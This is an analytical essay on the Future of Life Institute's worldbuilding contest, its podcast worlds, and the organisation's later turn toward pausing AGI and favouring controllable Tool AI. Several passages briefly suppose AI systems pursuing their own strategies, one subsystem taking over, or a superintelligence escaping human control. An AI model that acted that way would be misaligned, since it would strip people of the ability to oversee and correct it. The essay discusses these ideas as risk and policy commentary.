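The only AGI in the story, a DeepMind system called Siren, is a separate danger. Its makers carefully screen people before letting them hear the music it composes, and monitor them afterwards. Vassar says giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately. He finds it "extremely contrived" that AGI could arrive even as fast as it does in his story and still be handled well enough to leave humanity more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival.

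As an illustration of how these two judgements combine, if the society has a 30% chance of lasting, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the AGI, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.3%. That figure leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive that early.

Vassar did try to keep his world realistic. He avoided assumptions with less than about a 10% chance of being true, but that rule still allows very improbable worlds, because all the assumptions have to hold at once. For example, five independent assumptions with a 50% chance each will all hold about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). If each has a 10% chance, the chance that all five hold is 1 in 100,000.

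Real assumptions are rarely independent. Suppose the first of five has a 50% chance of holding, and if it does, each of the other four has an 80% chance. The chance that all five hold is then about 20%. A world is more likely when its parts make one another more likely, so FLI's demand for internal consistency helps make a world plausible as well as a good story.

An equally detailed catastrophe would be just as unlikely by this arithmetic. Low odds for each world can also add up. If each of the eight worlds had a 3% chance and no two could happen together, there would be roughly a one in four chance of getting one of them. The chance that AI goes well is the combined chance of all the good futures, so the improbability of details like the kidnappers' accounts and Taliban theme parks in Hall of Mirrors matters very little. Vassar's doubt about surviving AGI matters much more because it applies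 to every world in the contest, all of which had to have AGI by 2040.

The usual reply is that a scenario can be useful without being a forecast, and FLI had told entrants that they weren't making predictions. Vassar describes Hall of Mirrors as partly a prediction and partly a preference, which might guide society towards what it describes. One part of a scenario can also be useful without the rest. In Digital Nations, rising seas drive most Tongans abroad and the UN recognises Tonga as a state without territory. Less than a year after FLI announced the winners, nearby Tuvalu revealed plans to become the first digital nation. The entry was about a different country, and Tuvalu had only begun to copy its land digitally, but anyone who had read the entry had already thought about a country losing its land. Similarly, researchers could work on Yass's test even if nobody ever invents Bright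 Moss.

This defence fails, though, if the useful part depends on a lucky assumption somewhere else in the world.

### Convenient facts about AI

Several teams made the AI in their worlds safer by assuming that something would limit its spread or speed. In Crossing Points, AGI needs so much computing power that it remains rare, and mostly governments and companies use it. In Hall of Mirrors, high costs and poor funding slow AGI down. Digital Nations has "digital persons", conscious AIs that people bring up like children. They become anxious if they think too fast, and they are slow to upgrade themselves because upgrading disturbs their sense of who they are. The team told Riesen they had to find something to prevent a runaway explosion of computing.

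In AI for the People, AI systems live partly in implants in human brains, so they share an interest in keeping the planet habitable. Riesen asked what would stop one of them from identifying only with its servers in orbit. Bornfree thought the AIs would enjoy having human senses, and that people could negotiate the rest. In Computing Counsel, each AI adviser contains several subsystems that compete for control, and it runs on chips that can't alter themselves or be easily copied. Mark L. called this "sort of a hand wave" and said he had no good answer for how to keep one subsystem from taking over.

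A commenter predicted this when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the contest, saying that people who had to reach a good ending would change facts nobody controls. Readers can't learn how to make AI safe from a world where it was never very dangerous. In its notes on Core Central, FLI praises the "realistic sense of multipolarity and messiness" and credits it to the way the seven authors worked, but realistic politics doesn't answer this objection either.

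To Light is the main exception. Yass assumes that AI systems will start pursuing their own strategies quite suddenly, that people usually get things wrong the first time, and that this time they won't get another try. His characters reach the good ending through research and diplomacy. They also need luck, because the test has to work, but preparation can improve their chances.

AI has moved faster than some of the teams assumed. Mark L. had placed the backlash against AI art a year or two later than it came. The bigger problem is in Vassar's world, where in 2045 Siren is the only AI that can do important original mathematics or make even the smallest contribution to physics. But *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, and that found a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of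 numbers. It multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, while applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

That is original mathematics on a problem researchers had studied for decades, and it came twenty years before the date of Vassar's story. It doesn't make AlphaEvolve an AGI by his definition, which requires a system to beat any human at any task. But he had used mathematics and physics as examples to illustrate how far ordinary AI would remain from Siren. His best guess in 2023 was that AGI would come much more slowly than in his story, and that humanity would survive for that reason.

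## The hopeful series beside FLI's warnings, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI published the letter on 22 March 2023, less than six months before the podcast began, and 31,810 people have signed it. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nine days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that FLI wasn't asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

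The labs didn't pause. A six-month pause starting on the day of the letter would have ended on 22 September, and by then FLI had released four of its eight episodes about worlds with AGI.

The letter ends hopefully. "Humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI," FLI wrote, describing a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of the powerful systems they have already built while society adapts. Labs would spend the time making those systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand. This future needed little more than the AI of 2023, while every world in the contest had to have AGI by 2040.

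Some critics objected to the hope as much as to the warning. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who wrote the first paper cited in FLI's letter, replied that it was dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They thought such language exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility away from the people who build them. Wertheim, in *AI as Symptom and Dream*, quotes another part of their reply, which links FLI to a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people.

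That description fits few of the podcast's worlds. Digital Nations does have conscious digital persons, but Crossing Points is about people whom technology leaves out. The critics' main point is harder to answer, because a story in which AGI cures most diseases and a warning that it might kill everyone both treat AGI as the thing that matters, and can make a biased hiring system look like a small problem.

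### A good future as a reason to wait

FLI explains why it uses both hope and warning on its project page *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*. It says that dystopian stories warn people while inspiring ones guide them, and it calls hopeful stories "both compass and catalyst." This doesn't explain why someone who wants the hopeful future would agree to slower AI development.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a long essay, Aguirre argues that people could lose everything by rushing to build AGI, while almost everyone will still get its benefits if they wait until they can build it safely. Tegmark, FLI's president, makes the same case in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024, where he writes that beneficial AGI will be worth the wait if it takes another couple of decades.

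Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future with safe AGI is worth 100 and a failed attempt is worth nothing. Rushing succeeds half the time, so its expected value is 50. Waiting lowers the value of success by 10 because the benefits arrive later, but it raises the chance of success to 60%. Its expected value is 0.6 × 90 = 54, so waiting is better. If safe AGI were worth only 40, rushing would be better, with an expected value of 20 against 0.6 × 30 = 18 for waiting. The more valuable people think a future with safe AGI would be, the more delay they should accept to reach it safely.

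The result holds only if waiting improves the odds and nobody else builds AGI in the meantime. It also treats humanity as one person. Aguirre admits that slower progress in medicine is "a real cost", and it would fall mostly on people who die of a disease that AGI might have cured.

Other forecasters have followed a warning with a hopeful scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo and his team became famous for *AI 2027*, which predicted that AI agents would rapidly take over programming. In July 2026 they published Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list and a positive vision. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bornfree's reason for writing such visions and adds that AI systems increasingly know that they are AIs.

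### When hope encourages a race

Tegmark's essay also contains the best argument that hopeful stories can undercut a warning. He criticises a strategy he attributes to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In this strategy, a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly, gain a military advantage, and share the benefits with countries that joined it. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant.

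Tegmark thinks this would push China to race too, and that both sides would then neglect safety. He calls it a suicide race because both sides lose if either builds an AGI that nobody can control, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. The "hopium" in his title is the belief that the winner will stay in control.

His argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it. He considers that very likely, having run an AI safety research group since 2017. Someone who expects the control problem to be solved in time could accept everything else he says about races and still prefer Amodei's strategy.

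Tegmark doesn't mention FLI's contest, and nobody seems to have turned his argument against it. But the contest's rules guaranteed entrants an AGI that left the world in decent shape, which is the part of Amodei's story Tegmark finds least believable. The worldbuilds have one advantage over Amodei's strategy, which is that their makers had to explain how the world avoided an arms race. A listener may still remember only the drug that cures most diseases, and not the alliance that came before it.

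AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI tilts debates about AI's effects on society, and that the current course has come to seem inevitable. The institute is writing about AI companies, but FLI's rules had a similar effect on entrants. They could describe treaties, inspections and delays, but not a world that had decided against building AGI or had put it off until 2050. If one purpose of the exercise was to help people choose a future, the rules excluded the largest choice, which was whether to build AGI at all or to wait decades.

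There is little support for the opposite suspicion, that FLI uses hopeful stories as cover for a campaign to slow AI down. No critic seems to have made this charge, and FLI campaigns for limits openly and under its own name. It did say in 2022 that it wanted better descriptions of AI's benefits to help its messaging, but an organisation looking for cover would have little reason to demand worlds in which AGI arrives within eighteen years.

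In the experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, positive messages reduced support for regulation. That experiment is still the closest thing to a test of whether hope makes warnings less effective.

### From AGI to controllable tools

FLI's position became firmer after the podcast. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) argues that humanity should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He posted the first version four weeks after the last episode of *Imagine A World* and the current one in March 2025. The essay gives his own opinions, though its website, Keep The Future Human, describes them as compatible with FLI's position.

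Aguirre sorts AI systems by how autonomous, general, and capable they are. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is extremely capable but does only one thing. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them with careful management. AGI has all three, and he would not allow anyone to build it for now.

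He calls what remains "Tool AI", and thinks it could provide almost everything people want from AGI. Medical researchers, for example, could use powerful tools to speed up their own work without a data centre full of artificial geniuses. People would have to make the important decisions, and any autonomous system would need a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee would give a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers already do this for aircraft, and he hopes mathematical proof could eventually do it for AI, for instance by establishing that a human can always switch a system off.

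Tool AI would still bring large job losses and manipulation, and it could help people make chemical weapons. Aguirre asks whether people can manage such tools and answers "a clear...maybe". Even that answer applies only while the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

In a February 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Aguirre said that FLI had taken on more advocacy since the pause letter. It still wanted a pause in AGI development until there was a much better system for managing the risks. He compared humanity with a superintelligence to ten kindergartners who bring in a chief executive to help with their problems. The children could not control someone more knowledgeable and persuasive than they are, and he was not sure that humans could control a superintelligence any better.

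On 22 October 2025, FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work would be "done safely and controllably". More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total has since passed 134,000.

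FLI released a US poll at the same time. In FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Chase Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark says in the same release that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent, so the 64% is the better measure of support for the statement.

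Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Siren, the AGI in Hall of Mirrors, would qualify, so under the statement nobody could build it until both conditions were met. To Light fits the statement better, because its researchers test an AI's intentions before anyone releases it.

FLI and a broad coalition went further in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have signed. It repeats the call for a prohibition and contrasts a "race to replace" people with a "better path" of trustworthy, controllable tools. The coalition also says that nobody should design AI systems that improve themselves autonomously or that deserve legal personhood. Designing the digital persons of Digital Nations, who upgrade themselves, would break both rules.

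So the good future FLI promotes in 2026 doesn't need AGI, and for now excludes it. Aguirre ends his essay by saying that people can decide to go further once they have strong safety guarantees and have held a global dialogue, an option that Keep The Future Human says "continues to be ours to pursue". But if AGI takes the extra couple of decades that Tegmark mentioned in 2024, it will arrive in about 2044, four years later than the contest's rules allowed.

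FLI's creative contests changed in the same direction. Its 2024 contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, awarded $70,000 for works about the risks of superintelligence. In 2025 it offered more than $100,000 for digital media based on Aguirre's essay, and the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Creative contest to raise awareness of AI existential risks*. Entrants could also write about Tool AI, since the essay covers it.

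In February 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in five US states. FLI will spend up to $8 million on it, according to its *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026), eighty times the prize money it advertised in 2022. Aguirre argued for tools again on FLI's main podcast in May 2026, in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026). Episodes from that October and November were mostly about dangers, including rogue bots and people's emotional attachment to machines.

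### Worldbuilding after the contest

The Foresight Institute has done more than FLI to continue the worldbuilding method. It ran its own challenge, also set in 2045. In the winning world, Cities of Orare, AI-powered prediction markets help governments across Africa and elsewhere make policy. In *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, a podcast interview with the winners, Foresight says that a detailed scenario should lead people to ask what they can do now to bring it about.

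Foresight followed this with a course that FLI lists among its own projects. Students write scenarios for 2035 and learn backcasting, which means starting from a future they want and working out the steps that lead to it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, elte announced a free online version called *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*. It was meant for newcomers, especially those outside technical fields, and elte said it probably had little new for people who already worry about AI. The guest lecturers include Ada Palmer, who wrote the *Terra Ignota* novels that had prepared Yass for the contest, and Aguirre, whose subject is existential risk. The course therefore covers risks as well as hopeful futures, much as Riesen recommended.

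In August 2025, Foresight published AI Pathways, two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who runs its Existential Hope programme. One describes a future with Tool AI, and Aguirre was among the experts who contributed to that scenario. The other describes a future shaped by "d/acc" (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration), in which people speed up protective technologies and spread control of them widely.

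Erkers discussed both scenarios on FLI's main podcast on 26 September 2025, in *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI*. FLI introduced them as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI". The conversation covered the trade-off between safety and speed, the drawbacks of decentralization, and whether the two futures could be combined. Entrants to the 2022 contest had to explain how their world survived AGI, while Petrini and Erkers could ask whether a world needs it. Their scenarios don't assume that AGI is inevitable, but they raise the question of how to stop everyone from building it when some companies and governments want it, which contest entrants didn't have to answer.

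### Effects on policy and research

*Imagine A World* and the contest behind it have no documented effect on policy or research. FLI hoped that the worlds would "inspire real-world initiatives", but neither FLI nor anyone else has named one that they inspired. Foresight's challenge and course also have no documented effect so far.

FLI's work on risks has left more of a record. Aguirre told Filan that its staff had been heavily involved in work on the EU's AI Act and had testified in the US Congress. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. The comparison is unfair because FLI employs people to lobby for rules and nobody lobbied for Crossing Points.

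The idea of an AI assistant with a legal duty to its user came out of FLI's 2019 meeting and reappears in Aguirre's essay as a way to stop companies from gaining too much power over people. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* similarly calls for AI systems working in health, finance, law or therapy to fulfil the same duties as human professionals. FLI hasn't said that this demand comes from the meeting, and no legislature is known to have adopted it because of the declaration.
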